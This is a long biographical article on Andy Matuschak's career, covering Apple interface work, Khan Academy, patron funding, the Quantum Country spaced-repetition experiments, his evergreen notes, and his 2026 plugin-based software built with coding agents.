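# Andy Matuschak: from Apple engineer to independent researcher on tools for thought

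## Apple, Khan Academy and research paid for by patrons

Andy Matuschak is a software engineer, designer and researcher who makes interfaces meant to help people think and learn. He helped build iOS, the iPhone's operating system, at Apple, and then led research and development at Khan Academy, a non-profit that teaches school subjects online for free. In early 2019 he left to pursue his own ideas. Until he took leave from independent research, he lived mainly on monthly payments from several hundred people who follow his work. His best-known project is Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing that he made with the physicist Michael Nielsen.

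Matuschak calls his subject "tools for thought". A tool for thought is a notation, medium or piece of software that changes what its users can think or do. *Tools for thought*, one of his public working notes, traces the term to a 1980 paper on notation by the computer scientist Kenneth Iverson. In *Growing ideas with Andy Matuschak* (2020), an episode of the Metamuse podcast, he gave numerals as an example. Multiplying in Roman numerals is very hard. In Hindu-Arabic numerals, a 6 in the tens place means sixty but adds just as a plain 6 does, so anyone who knows the small sums can do large ones column by column.

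Much of his software relies on spaced repetition, in which people practise recalling something at growing intervals so that they remember it for a long time with little practice. Someone who learns a fact today and still recalls it after five days might next practise it after two weeks, then after one month, two months and four months. Each practice takes a few seconds.

### Apple

As a boy Matuschak wrote video game engines. Later he worked with roommates on an early graphics program for Mac OS X, released open-source software for other developers and studied at Caltech. He joined Apple as an intern and stayed on as a software engineer. As Matuschak wrote in *Reflections on 2020 as an independent researcher* (2021), he spent five years there. About five more at Khan Academy followed, ending in early 2019, which puts the Apple years at roughly 2009 to 2014. (In 2023 he told the podcaster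 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andy Matuschak — The reason most learning tools fail*, that he had been gone for eight years, so the dates may be off by one.)

Matuschak says he focused on multitouch, animation and coordination between apps while at Apple. He worked on the left-to-right swipe that returns an iPhone user to the previous screen, and on the parallax effect, in which layers of the display shift against each other as the phone tilts.

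Animation of this kind is harder than it looks. Programmers commonly specify a movement by its start, end, duration and a curve for its speed. This doesn't specify what should happen if the user touches the screen halfway through, so the user usually has to wait. The alternative is to treat the thing on the screen as an object with mass. A scrolling list on an iPhone slows down like something sliding across a table, and a finger can catch it at any moment. In *Andy Matuschak on physically-informed digital interface design*, Matuschak told Devon Zuegel that this makes the interface feel under the user's control the whole time.

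Matuschak was officially an engineer, but for several years he spent much of each day beside a designer in Apple's human interface lab, passing prototypes back and forth. The designer adjusted values in the working prototype and Matuschak adjusted the design. His mentor Ken Kocienda called the wider method "demo-driven development". While Matuschak was building the swipe gesture, he showed it every day or two to designers, engineers and executives, and Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, would come by his office to try it and suggest changes. Matuschak explained in *2020-11-14 Patreon update* (2020) that the demos improved the gesture and also let managers see, as the work went on, who coped well with which sort of difficulty. They could then choose the next team on that evidence instead of on job titles.

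The most intense stretch began in late 2012, when Apple dismissed Scott Forstall, the executive behind the iPhone's software, and put Jony Ive, who had previously run only hardware design, in charge of software design too. Ive wanted to redesign the whole operating system and every app Apple shipped with it, and to get the result to developers by early June. Matuschak led at least half a dozen system-wide projects in those seven months. One of them, "digital white", was based on the observation that white objects are never quite white, because they pick up colour and light from their surroundings. His prototypes used the phone's gyroscope to make parts of the screen shimmer faintly as the phone moved, to show users what they could tap now that buttons would no longer imitate physical ones. Apple dropped the idea because it drained too much power and Ive found it "a bit… carnival".

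Matuschak remembered those months as among the most exhilarating of his life. Still, *In praise of the particular, and other lessons from 2023* (2024) says that although his days at Apple felt good, he was deeply dissatisfied at the end of each year, because somebody else could have done his projects and the difference would not have mattered. He had become interested in education research and started writing about it, and Khan Academy got in touch. Moving there cut his income by two thirds.

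### Khan Academy

He brought a colleague with him, the designer May-Li Khoe. According to Zuegel's *May-Li Khoe on pulling inspiration from the physical world in digital design*, Khoe had worked on the first iPhone and the first version of Find My iPhone, and had helped invent Force Touch, Apple's pressure-sensing technology. Khoe became vice-president of design at Khan Academy, where the two started a research and development group.

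The group worked with teachers on new kinds of interactive lesson. One project dealt with "manipulatives", teachers' word for objects, such as counting blocks, that children handle while learning arithmetic. A child can arrange a dozen blocks to see that 12 splits into three fours, which the digits don't show. The group designed digital manipulatives to reveal properties of numbers that are otherwise hidden.

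Another project dealt with open-ended questions. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but an explanation or an argument has no single right form, and Khan Academy had far too many students for teachers to read everything. Part of the group's approach was to have students discuss their work with each other. The group then had to design a way to show students their peers' comments without inviting abuse.

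Matuschak later drew a distinction between these efforts that also applies to his independent work. On the open-ended questions, his team acted almost as an in-house consultancy. Somebody had a problem, however vague, so Apple's habits carried over. The team could judge a demo against that problem, and a deadline could force useful compromises. Other projects had no client and no clear problem statement. The main task was to find a problem worth solving, and Matuschak admits that in most cases the group never did. For that sort of work, he came to think that long walks and hours of talk over lunch were more useful than a demo every other day. He does not treat the distinction as strict, and says that some demos and some desperation help research too.

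Matuschak seems to have left for two reasons. He told Metamuse that he had become somewhat disillusioned with institutional education and more curious about adults who read and write for a living. He also recalled that the group often depended on a few very large donors, and that the stress was tremendous when one declined to give again. When he later reread his five-year goals from the start of 2019, he found that he had been fixated on funding. He wanted an income steady enough to let him choose his own projects, and he feared that funders' interests would distort the work.

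### Why companies underfund new interfaces

Matuschak has an economic argument for why a startup, the obvious next step for someone with his background, would have been the wrong one. A public good is something whose maker cannot stop others from using it, and which one person's use does not use up. In *Novel user interface ideas are public goods*, he argues that interface ideas come close to this. They cost a great deal to invent and little to copy. Adobe worked out many interactions for Photoshop and Illustrator, and its younger rivals Sketch and Figma could copy them without paying for the years of research. Apple spent years on its multitouch interface, which Google copied in under a year, suffering little in the lawsuits that followed. A company that expects to be copied will spend less on invention than the ideas are worth to everyone who uses them.

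The argument depends on how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep, and the examples are mixed. Matuschak records a counter-argument from Conor White-Sullivan, co-founder of the note-taking app Roam, that Figma needed a product ten times better, in a neglected part of the market, to win a quarter of it, and that this came after 30 years of dominance by Adobe. Three decades of dominance is a large return. Matuschak answers that Adobe holds its position by locking customers in, so it has more reason to invest in sales and training than in new interfaces. He also allows that video games can profit from new interface ideas, and Photoshop itself was built by a company.

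So the argument better explains why companies stop inventing than why they never start. Matuschak describes a similar worry in *Lessons from 2021* (2022). He counts Mathematica, VisiCalc and Photoshop as successes, but asks how much basic exploration continues once such a tool has become a business. His model of a company that kept exploring is Pixar, whose graphics research made new kinds of film possible and whose films paid for more research. He had no theory of how his own work could form a similar loop. He also complains that a "huge project" in Silicon Valley lasts a year or two, when in research it may last ten.

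Universities exist partly to pay for public goods, so the argument also has to explain why they would not fund this work. Matuschak thinks that human-computer interaction, the academic field nearest to his own, rewards elaborate evaluations of uninteresting systems and discourages people from building ambitious ones. He calls this wording inflammatory and asks readers to correct him. In *how we interact with our tools*, Adam Wiggins similarly complains that "a sense of scientific rigor" weighs the field down, and he prefers industrial laboratories like Bell Labs. Wiggins is not neutral, since he founded such a lab, Ink & Switch, and has been one of Matuschak's sponsors. Both men are informed readers of the field, but they offer impressions of it rather than a survey.

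### Living on memberships

In *To what extent can patronage fund the creation of tools for thought?*, Matuschak calls patronage a promising alternative, "at least at small scale". A grant from Emergent Ventures, a small-grants programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, covered his first year's expenses. Meanwhile, Nielsen pushed him to open a page on Patreon, a website that collects monthly payments from supporters, long before Matuschak thought they needed one. By the time the grant ran out, patrons were covering most of his costs.

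In 2020 the page offered memberships at $5, $20 and $100 a month, with the same benefits except that the top tier included public credit. Members receive essays on work in progress (the "Letters from the lab", some of which he later makes public), invitations to events and early access to prototypes. In 2022 he held about two dozen events, including office hours and seminars for which he asked everyone to read the paper beforehand. The main results of the research are free to everyone.

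Members' reasons for paying are less clear. Matuschak surveyed them in December 2020, and about a quarter replied. The vast majority said they wanted to make future work happen, and relatively few cited the exclusive essays. Yet growth had picked up when he began sharing those essays that May, and the rate at which patrons left had fallen by about half. The members who replied were probably the most committed, and few people like to describe a gift as a purchase. In *Three years of crowdfunded research* (2023), Matuschak compares his programme to American public broadcasting, where membership is mostly a donation but presenters constantly mention the gifts that members receive.

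He has published his income as comparisons with academic pay, not in dollars.

| Letter | Income | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Matuschak on 2020 | Roughly a graduate student's fellowship | In a median month, 9% joined and 3% left |
| Matuschak on 2021 | About three quarters of an NSF CAREER grant; growth stopped mid-year | Around 650 patrons; 1–3% left each month |
| Matuschak on 2022 | Between a graduate student and junior faculty; flat | About 2% left each month |
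| Matuschak on 2023 | Between a postdoc and junior faculty; down 5% | Up 18%, with a shift to the cheaper tiers |

The CAREER grant is a US National Science Foundation award for early-career faculty scientists. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *On Independent Research II*, put it at about $100,000 a year for five years, which would mean Matuschak's income in 2021 would have been about $75,000. The comparison makes him seem slightly better funded than he was, because a professor normally draws a university salary as well and spends the grant on research, while Matuschak had to live on his funding.

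With 650 patrons and 2% leaving each month, Matuschak loses 13 a month, or about 1,560 over ten years. His own estimate was that 1,650 new members would have to come and go in a decade just to keep his income steady. He found that once the membership was established, little he did affected how quickly members left. New members come from new visitors to the page, who come when he publishes something that attracts attention. In 2021 he wrote about 45,000 words, his most ever, but mostly in essays that only patrons could read, and growth stopped. In 2023 most of his new subscribers came from a single podcast interview with Patel.

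Matuschak told Patel that marketing makes it hard to be honest with oneself about which questions matter, and even about the results. In his letter on 2022, he wrote that if his membership income fell too far, he would rather look for grants and other funding than take up "growth marketing". To help himself stay honest, he tries to write publicly about what is confusing or failing in his projects.

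Matuschak acknowledges that few people could copy him. Crowdfunding suits work that already has something to show and that a broad public with money to spare can follow; he doubts that marine geology would attract many backers. It does not pay for a team, so he has hired contractors with separate gifts from a few donors. He also started with savings from the technology industry and low household costs. Even so, after about two and a half years on Patreon, he wrote in *Shadows of the future, after Michael Nielsen* that the income still did not feel secure. He risked only having to take a well-paid job working on something he did not care about, whereas a laboratory scientist who gave up a post to try the same thing might have to start a career again.

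## Quantum Country and Orbit: building memory practice into a text

Long before Quantum Country, Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang wrote a textbook on quantum computing that researchers have cited more than 50,000 times. Nielsen then turned to open science and to software for researchers. In 2015 he published a free online textbook on neural networks, which he took down in November 2026, citing existential risk from AI. He and Matuschak put the first chapter of Quantum Country online in March 2019. In *Quantum Country Tutorials*, the quantum computing research project EPiQC recommends the chapters, crediting the explanations to Nielsen and naming Matuschak as his collaborator.

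### The complaint about books

Two months after the launch, Matuschak described a common embarrassment in *Why books donʼt work*. Someone spends six to nine hours reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. When the book later comes up in conversation, they can sketch its main claims but get stuck at the first probing question. When this happens to Matuschak, he has sometimes forgotten the details. Just as often, he finds that he never understood the idea, though he thought he did while reading.

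Matuschak blames the form of the book. Educators use "transmissionism" as an insult for the belief that people absorb knowledge just by hearing or reading it. Few authors believe this, but a book gives its readers nothing to do except read the next sentence. People who do learn from books ask themselves whether they followed a point, connect it to other things they know and decide when to reread, which psychologists call metacognition. Matuschak cites research suggesting that many adults lack these skills, and that people find them especially hard to use on unfamiliar material. Textbooks help by supplying exercises, but readers must still choose which to do and work out what to do when stuck. He thinks this is partly why people pay for courses built around textbooks that they could read alone.

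The evidence that books fail is thin. Matuschak found no formal studies of how much readers absorb, and says he can only appeal to intuition. In an online discussion of the essay, also titled *Why books don't work*, one commenter objected that it is premature to explain a failure that nobody has established. Tyler Cowen, whose grants programme was supporting Matuschak at the time, suggested in an interview that readers may remember what they need and clear space for the next thing (quoted in *Tyler Cowen in his Econtalk interview refutes Andy Matuschak's claim*, 2019). That seems right for books people read for a point of view or a few ideas, which Matuschak exempts, but less so for readers who wanted the details and are startled that they can't recall them.

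Matuschak wanted a medium in which the obvious way of reading would also be an effective way of learning. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) set out a wider programme that October in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* They argue that the best tools contain original discoveries about their subject. Interviewing users of Roman numerals might have helped a designer in ancient Rome improve them, but it would not have led to Hindu-Arabic numerals, which required deep mathematical insight. A team therefore has to do research and build software together, with each changing the other, an approach they call "insight through making".

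They also think that toolmakers should work on problems they really want to solve. Their cautionary example is Logo, a programming language that Seymour Papert hoped children would use to explore mathematics, including differential geometry. As far as they know, no professional geometer uses it, so they wonder whether Logo leaves out the most important ideas. This is why they wrote Quantum Country about a hard subject in which Nielsen had done research, even though an easier one would have attracted more readers. The essay also sketches videos with built-in memory practice, and "executable books" whose readers could change the code of, say, a climate model and see what happens.

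The hypertext developer Mark Bernstein objected to the opening of the essay in a post also called *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* In that opening, the two men express disappointment that computers have been less transformative than language and writing. Bernstein calls this the wrong standard because a tool as transformative as language would lead to a world nobody can foresee, which makes the ambition too large to guide a design. Quantum Country itself had the much smaller aim of helping people remember a chapter.

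### Reading the first chapter

Matuschak and Nielsen call their form the mnemonic medium: a text with spaced repetition built into it. *Quantum computing for the very curious*, the first chapter of Quantum Country, opens with the question of whether aliens would have computers. It then explains that a quantum computer works with qubits, and that the state of a qubit is a vector in a two-dimensional space. After a few minutes, the reader comes to a set of prompts, including one about how many dimensions the state space of a qubit has. The reader thinks of an answer, clicks to see the correct one, marks whether they remembered it and reads on. The chapter has 112 prompts, some of which deliberately test the same fact in different words.

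A reader who makes an account gets an email about a week later with a link to a review session. In the earliest version this first interval was a day, and later in 2019 it was five days. The session usually takes a few minutes and contains only the prompts that are due, so the reader doesn't have to plan what to practise or when. Each correct answer lengthens the interval before a prompt's next review, and each wrong answer shortens it, for instance from two weeks to five days in the 2019 version.

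People who use general spaced repetition programs such as Anki often write their own prompts. Nielsen had argued that they must, because writing a prompt is part of understanding the idea. Quantum Country instead gives readers prompts written by Matuschak and Nielsen. The two tentatively suggest that this still works because writing prompts is a difficult skill, so readers gain more from an expert's prompts than they lose by not writing their own. They keep each prompt to one small point, make the early ones trivial and avoid "orphans", which connect to nothing else the reader is learning.

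One reader on the forum LessWrong worried that prompts designed for novices would interrupt experts. The only evidence on this is anecdotal. A reader with a PhD in the field told the authors that the prompts had significantly improved their understanding of material the reader already knew.

In his 2024 talk *How Might We Learn?*, Matuschak reported that the median reader practised for about an hour and a half in total, over five rounds. That reader could then go more than two months without practice and still answer at least 90% of the 112 prompts correctly. Most people need about four hours to read the chapter, so practice adds a little under 40% to the reading time, or about 48 seconds per prompt, spread over several months.

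Matuschak and Nielsen also claim that each extra minute of practice brings a larger return than the last. They measured "demonstrated retention", the longest gap between two reviews after which a reader still answered correctly. In their 2019 data, it averaged just over two days per prompt after one review and 54 days after six. But readers can't demonstrate retention over a gap longer than the software gives them, and the software lengthens the gaps after each success. The rising curve therefore partly reflects the schedule, though the two-month result doesn't depend on the curve's shape. Matuschak and Nielsen acknowledged in 2019 that if they had started with a two-month gap, the curve might have started high and the exponential growth might have disappeared. Matuschak's *Quantum Country data analyses* lists a later analysis titled "Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential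 benefit of practice".

### The nine withheld prompts

In *What is the causal impact of the mnemonic medium’s review sessions*, Matuschak calls the retention data "correlative" because people who complete five rounds of practice are unusually persistent and might have remembered a good deal anyway. In 2019 he and Nielsen ran a small trial in which some readers went two weeks without reviewing eight of the prompts. Accuracy on those prompts fell from 91% to 87% among the 25 readers who waited, and rose from 89% to 96% among the 16 who reviewed as usual.

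A larger trial followed in 2020, which Matuschak describes in *2020-01 Quantum Country efficacy experiment*. When people registered, the software assigned 40% to read the normal chapter and 60% to read a version that left out one set of nine prompts but kept the text explaining those ideas. A third of the second group (20% of all readers) would first see the nine prompts in a review five days later, and the rest after a month. The software mixed these prompts with others to make the test less noticeable.

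In his 2024 talk, Matuschak compared three groups of readers after a month:

| Practice on the nine prompts before the test | All readers | Quarter of readers who missed most while reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most missed the hardest three; about 30% missed the middle three and 15% the easiest three | Most forgot two thirds |
| While reading, with another try the next day at any they missed | Noticeably better, though many still missed some | About half forgot around half |
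| The same, plus one round after a week | At least 90% answered each prompt correctly | Did "quite well" |

The extra round took less than a minute, at about six seconds a prompt, which seems remarkably little time for the gain in recall. However, the three groups do not come from a single trial. Matuschak's *In-essay Quantum Country prompts boost performance on first repetition* compares readers from the 2020 trial, who had not practised, with readers from a 2021 trial, who had. The 2021 trial, described in *2021-04 Quantum Country schedule experiment*, varied the first interval from one week to three months and gave readers another try after a day at prompts they had missed. The third group's timetable matches one of the 2021 schedules. So the readers in the table registered at different times and were not randomly assigned to practise. The benefit also varied by prompt. Practice while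 reading, with the next-day retry, raised recall from 42% to about 70% on the two hardest prompts, but only from 89% to 91% on the easiest.

The 2020 trial also had a comparison group, and its results point the same way. In *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third*, Matuschak reports that most readers who practised normally got all nine prompts right after a month, and almost none missed more than two. Most of those who had not practised those prompts missed at least three, and about a third missed five or more. Matuschak planned to discard readers in the normal group who had repeated the nine prompts fewer than twice, but not to screen the other group for diligence, which would exaggerate the benefit of practice. But the comparison group still practised the other 103 prompts, some of which cover related ideas. This probably raised their scores, so someone who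 only read the text might have done worse. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference.

More surprisingly, the length of the wait hardly mattered. Matuschak reports in *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal* that the median reader who had not practised got five of the nine right after five days (average 5.4) and six after a month (average 6.1). Readers of the normal chapter averaged 6.6 when they first met these prompts, minutes after reading the explanation. So the unpractised readers probably could not have answered most of the questions they missed after a month even on the day they read the chapter. Matuschak concludes in his notes that the trial mainly measured the effect of practice, not forgetting. In the talk, though, he presented the same results as showing how much people would forget without reinforcement, which his notes don't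 really support.

Many readers also dropped out. Matuschak counted them in January 2022, in *Longer initial intervals produce much lower completion rates (among 2021 QCVC readers)*, treating 103 of the 112 prompts as completion:

| First review after | Registered | Completed the prompts while reading | Completed a first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days (older schedule) | 10,081 | 2,076 | 979 |
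| 1 week | 316 | 62 | 22 |
| 2 weeks | 301 | 59 | 22 |
| 1 month | 313 | 69 | 14 |
| 2 months | 329 | 74 | 5 |

(He noticed that another count gave higher numbers for the one-week and two-week groups, so these figures are approximate.)

About a fifth of those who registered completed the chapter's prompts, and at most a tenth completed a first review. Readers who waited two months could have provided the most evidence about forgetting, but only five of them completed the review, and they were probably keener than average. The results for weaker readers may also rest on very few people. Matuschak notes in *Log* that the bottom quarter at 60 days in a related analysis was about six users. The trials are therefore good evidence that practice improves recall among people who keep going, but much weaker evidence of how a typical visitor would fare, since most left.

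### Remembering an answer and using an idea

The slow forgetting continued to puzzle Matuschak, who titled a letter to patrons "Quantum Country's suspiciously flat forgetting curves". One possible explanation is that the prompts hint too strongly at their answers. In *Quantum Country's high recall accuracy rates may mask forgetting because of cuing*, Matuschak contrasts them with the English–Swahili word pairs that psychologists often use in memory experiments. An English word gives no hint of its Swahili translation, but a question about a concept can lead the reader to the answer. For example, a question about the number of dimensions of a qubit's state space tells the reader that the state space matters and that the answer is a number. The reader might answer correctly but never think of the fact when a problem calls for it. If so, readers' scores could stay steady while their ability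 to use the material declines.

Matuschak has noticed a similar problem in his own practice, in which he maintains thousands of prompts in about ten minutes a day. After seeing a prompt a few times, he may recognise its wording and produce the answer without thinking, which he calls "parroting". He suspects that he can then recall the answer only when it is cued exactly as he practised it. Real problems don't come with such cues, so he does not always recognise which piece of knowledge he needs. He also complains that prompts stay the same for years when they could get deeper, and that they can feel unrelated to the project that made him want to learn.

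In their essay, he and Nielsen anticipate the objection that memory is not understanding, and answer that understanding depends on details. Nielsen had often taught students who thought they were stuck on the deep ideas of quantum mechanics but were really struggling with the notation, like someone trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words. They also cite Herbert Simon's research from the 1970s, which found that chess masters recognise between 25,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. This is good evidence that experts remember a great deal, but it doesn't show that practising prompts will make someone an expert, and they say only that the medium could plausibly speed up the process. Their closest evidence that it helps in practice is a reader who expected to get lost ten minutes into a technical seminar but followed it for 40 or 45.

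Matuschak's later letters suggest he became more doubtful. He summarises one, on memory systems and problem-solving practice, as "Difficulties in knowledge transfer", and another, on reading comprehension, as "Memory failures are often not the root problem". The 2020 trial fits the second conclusion, since readers missed more than a quarter of the nine prompts within minutes of reading.

Quantum Country was also a poor place to test whether people could use what they remembered. In *Quantum Country's readers are mostly driven by curiosity*, Matuschak says that most readers had no real need to know quantum computing. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, he rates the evidence as strong that people who complete the reviews remember the material, moderate that this takes little time, and "emerging" that they would remember much less without the reviews. He had no evidence yet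 that the effect extends to other subjects.

### Orbit

Matuschak built Orbit partly for authors writing about other subjects. An author adds prompts to an ordinary web page, and Orbit schedules the reviews, so that a reader can practise prompts from several texts in one place. In 2021 he wrote to patrons about releasing the code as open source. Somebody still had to write good prompts for each text. He summarised a letter about working with authors as "Text-writing needs prompt-writing needs text-writing", which suggests that an author can't easily finish an essay and leave the prompts to someone else.

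He hoped to use Orbit for more than memorizing facts. In *Timeful texts*, he and Nielsen point out that weekly sermons keep religious texts fresh in people's minds and connect them to daily life. Most books have no similar practice, so the two ask how an author could design a text that returns to its readers over months or years. They treat spaced repetition as only one way to do so.

Matuschak himself thinks Orbit fell short. In *Orbit*, he calls the current conception "overly memory-focused" and asks, "where's the poetry?" He also wants to develop the medium among people who need to be fluent in a subject, and to let readers choose which prompts they collect. A beginner reading Quantum Country could be expected to want all 112 prompts, but someone reading an article for two of its ideas does not want to practise the rest.

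Much of his work on the medium from 2021 onwards dealt with this problem of choice. He moved the prompts from the text into a separate floating layer, and later tried a prototype with 14 students, who practised material based on the passages they highlighted. He has since experimented with having AI write the prompts. He still describes Orbit as a platform for experiments, and the last update in his list of letters is from April 2024.

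## Working notes, reading software and his work since 2025

Many of the findings about Quantum Country's readers come from notes that Matuschak wrote mainly for himself but put online. He warns in *About these notes* that if a note seems confusing, he probably didn't write it for visitors. The collection has no index, so newcomers have to pick a note and follow its links. Many people ask to use the software behind the notes, but he hasn't released it, because he thinks taking on users too early could hold back its development.

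Matuschak wants his notes to solve a problem he described to Metamuse in 2020, when he said there didn't seem to be any effective practice for rolling daily insights up into something larger. Most people write what he calls transient notes, which help with the thought of the moment. After a year, he writes in *Most people take only transient notes*, they have a pile of notes that don't add up to anything. His alternative is the evergreen note, a note on one idea that its author means to revise and link to other notes over years. In *Evergreen notes*, he acknowledges an enormous debt to the Zettelkasten, or slip box, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's collection of linked paper notes. He uses a different name partly to keep some distance from the culture around Luhmann's method.

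### From one note to the next

Three of his notes about note-writing link to each other in turn. In the first, *Evergreen notes should be atomic*, Matuschak recommends that a note deal with only one thing, but with as much of that thing as possible. If a note is too broad, its writer may not notice that a new idea bears on something halfway down the page. If notes are too narrow, the links between them scatter and some connections become harder to see. He has no test for the right size. He compares the choice to the one programmers face when they divide a program into modules, and there he links to the next note, *Evergreen note titles are like APIs*.

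Matuschak thinks a good note title works like an API (application programming interface), the set of names and rules by which one program uses another without depending on how it works inside. He can put the title in a sentence elsewhere to refer to the whole argument behind it. In the first note, for instance, he used this note's title in the sentence "In this way, Evergreen note titles are like APIs." Over time, a single title can come to stand for a large tree of other notes.

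A link from there leads to Matuschak's *Prefer note titles with complete phrases to sharpen claims*. One of his examples is "Educational objectives often subvert themselves". A title like this pushes him to support the claim in the body of the note. He often starts writing without a title and waits for one to emerge. If he can't find a sharp one, either his thinking is unclear or the note covers several topics, so he breaks it up and writes first about the parts he understands best. This note links back to the one on atomic notes, where the chain began.

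Matuschak doesn't always follow his own rules. In *Prefer positive note titles to promote systematic theory*, he advises against titles of the form "X is bad", because a positive title brings out the theory behind the complaint and is easier to build on. But the outline in his *§Note-writing systems* includes "Tags are an ineffective association structure" and "Note-writing practices are generally ineffective".

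Matuschak argues for all this effort in *Evergreen note-writing helps insight accumulate*. He thinks a leap of insight usually requires developing many half-formed ideas at once, which is hard to do in the head. Notes let him return to each idea where he left it, and each covers so little that he can write it in well under half an hour. He also quotes Luhmann's warning that a slip box needs a number of years to reach critical mass, and until then only gives back what its owner put in. Anyone who tries the method therefore has to wait a long time to find out whether it works.

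### Working with the garage door up

Matuschak publishes his unfinished thinking partly because he enjoys seeing other people's. In *Work with the garage door up*, he borrows an image from the writer Robin Sloan of a woodworker near Sloan's studio who props his door open so passersby can see the tools and stacked boards. Matuschak contrasts this with social media accounts that mostly announce finished work. He suspects that showing the process attracts a more committed following in the long run. It also lets him avoid pitching, which he thinks corrupts the person doing it.

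Aspiring inventors have told Matuschak that it helps them to watch him reason about a problem and break down a project, as he once watched colleagues do in person. He now thinks that letting people watch him work is more valuable than his office hours or the writing he does to teach.

It is less clear whether evergreen notes improve anyone's thinking. In *Evergreen notes don't reflect the mental maps of one's mind*, someone who wrote more than a thousand of them in about two years found them definitely useful for learning but felt no better at connecting ideas. After finishing a note, the writer often struggled to recall more than one related note. Links from that one led them to many others, and they regularly discovered that they had already written almost exactly the same note and forgotten it.

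The links worked in these cases, since they led back to the lost note, but the writer's memory didn't improve. This counts against another title in Matuschak's outline, "Evergreen note maintenance approximates spaced repetition". The writer's account is only one person's impression, but Matuschak's evidence for the method is also mostly personal experience. He tested Quantum Country's prompts, by contrast, on thousands of readers.

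Matuschak is critical of note-taking as a hobby. In *“Better note-taking” misses the point; what matters is “better thinking”*, he argues that people fixate on notebooks and filing systems because these are the visible part of an invisible practice. He says taking notes is easy and feels like progress even when it is useless. He recommends the writer Sasha Chapin's essay *Notes Against Note-Taking Systems* as "a nice screed".

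### Why apps trap new ideas

Matuschak also complains in his outline that digital note systems focus on individual notes and do little to help people make sense of many notes together. Reading software has the same weakness, because people who write in the margins then struggle to compare one text with another. His recent work aims at malleable software, whose users can change the main interface as well as the settings. In *Apps and programming*, a talk he gave at MIT on 3 March 2026, he explained why such software is rare.

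Software is expensive to build, so a developer needs to sell the same package to as many people as possible. Users can adjust only what the developer thought to make adjustable. Many large apps accept plugins, small programs that add features, but usually confine each one to a side panel or pop-up window. They do this because the main working area of an app like Photoshop is so complicated that plugins would soon cause chaos if they could change it freely. But a film editor who spends thousands of hours in Adobe Premiere can't improve the part of the screen where they edit without rebuilding most of Premiere.

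Researchers have the same difficulty. If one invents a better way to edit text, experts won't adopt it unless it comes with everything their current word processor does. The researcher usually builds just enough of an editor to run a study, and the idea stays in that prototype. Good ideas from two laboratories end up in separate editors, so nobody can use both at once. Matuschak calls this "research purgatory".

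Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise code from instructions in ordinary language. They don't by themselves solve the problem of isolated apps, because an agent that builds a new app from scratch adds another one. In early 2026 Matuschak saw people who couldn't program using agents to make dashboards, toys and scripts that moved data between incompatible apps, but these were mostly peripheral to their main work.

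### Two plugins in one editor

The exception he found is Obsidian, the word processor he writes in. Its editor uses CodeMirror, an open-source framework by the programmer Marijn Haverbeke that has only a basic model of text, selections and edits. Everything else in Obsidian's editor, such as images, links and bulleted lists, is a plugin, so an outsider's plugin can use the same building blocks as those by Obsidian's own developers.

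Matuschak had coding agents build two plugins for Obsidian. The first helps him take notes on printed books he reads outdoors, where he finds it awkward to balance a notebook on his leg. Instead, he wears a microphone and talks while he reads. To point to a passage, he says "quote" and then its first few words, because three or four consecutive words are enough to identify almost any place in a book. Back at his desk, he pastes the recording into Obsidian and transcribes it. The plugin highlights the spoken quotations. When he clicks a button and selects the book's digital edition, the plugin replaces each quotation with the full passage and a link to its place in the book.

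The second plugin keeps the audio attached to the transcript. He can click on a word to hear himself say it. If he types a comment in the middle, the transcript splits in two around it, and each part keeps its own start and end times. If he deletes a sentence, playback skips it.

With both plugins on, he can fill in the quotations inside a transcript and still play the recording around them, though neither plugin contains any code about the other. This works because a CodeMirror plugin describes the change it needs instead of altering the screen directly. One plugin might specify small type for lines 5 to 18, and the other a yellow glow for a few words within them. CodeMirror combines the two descriptions and applies the result.

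CodeMirror similarly represents each edit as data and passes it through the plugins' filters, which can modify the edit before it takes effect. The transcript plugin's filter splits a transcript around anything inserted into it, whether a comment he typed or a passage from the other plugin.

In Emacs, a much older extensible editor, a plugin can change the text directly with one line of code. This makes plugins far easier to write, but those that touch the same text can break each other. Matuschak's example is Org mode, an Emacs package whose developers spent years rewriting how it folds sections and kept breaking other packages. CodeMirror's method avoids much of this but requires intricate programming, which had repeatedly led him to give up on Obsidian plugins. A few months before the talk, agents became good enough to write complex plugins without him supervising the code.

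He concludes that people who can't program might soon reshape complex software at will. The demonstration is better evidence for the value of CodeMirror's design than for that conclusion. Matuschak has programmed for more than two thirds of his life, and he knew which editor would allow such changes and how to describe what he wanted. He also designed both plugins. Plugins from strangers are more likely to be built on incompatible ideas of how a document should behave, and no rule for merging their requests can guarantee a result that makes sense to the user.

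### A reading environment made of plugins

For reading, Matuschak had no equivalent of Obsidian to extend. Researchers in human-computer interaction have invented many aids for readers, but each lives in its own prototype. He therefore built a reading environment on CodeMirror's principles and recreated several of these inventions as plugins, all working on the same research paper:

| Plugin | What it does in his prototype |
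|---|---|
| Scim | Colours sentences by their role: objectives green, methods blue, results orange |
| CiteSee | Tints citations according to whether the reader has read the cited work |
| Papeos | Links parts of a paper to the matching moments in its author's conference talk |
| LiquidText | Lets the reader squeeze sections together to bring distant passages closer |

He added a plugin for margin notes. These notes and the links to the conference talk both belong beside the text, so the environment has to keep them from overlapping. A plugin specifies only which passage an item belongs to, and the environment positions the item. When the reader squeezes a section, the notes beside it move too, although the margin-notes plugin has no code for squeezing. The environment can also draw a small overview of the whole paper with the same colours.

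The prototype shows that these ideas can share a page, but they are still confined to prototypes. A reader who wants them must switch to Matuschak's, just as they once had to switch to CiteSee's. By contrast, his writing plugins were useful to him at once because he already wrote in Obsidian.

### Designers and coding agents

Better plugins would mostly help people combine existing ideas, and Matuschak wants stranger ideas. He complains that the industry has confined machine intelligence to chat windows that have barely changed since he was a teenager. In his view, inventing a new kind of interface takes imaginative design, deep knowledge of the field it serves and fluent programming, and very few people have all three. Someone who can only program can still make a working interface, even if it is dull, while a designer or musician who can't program can only draw one. So nearly all the working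 interfaces that individuals invent come from programmers, imaginative or not.

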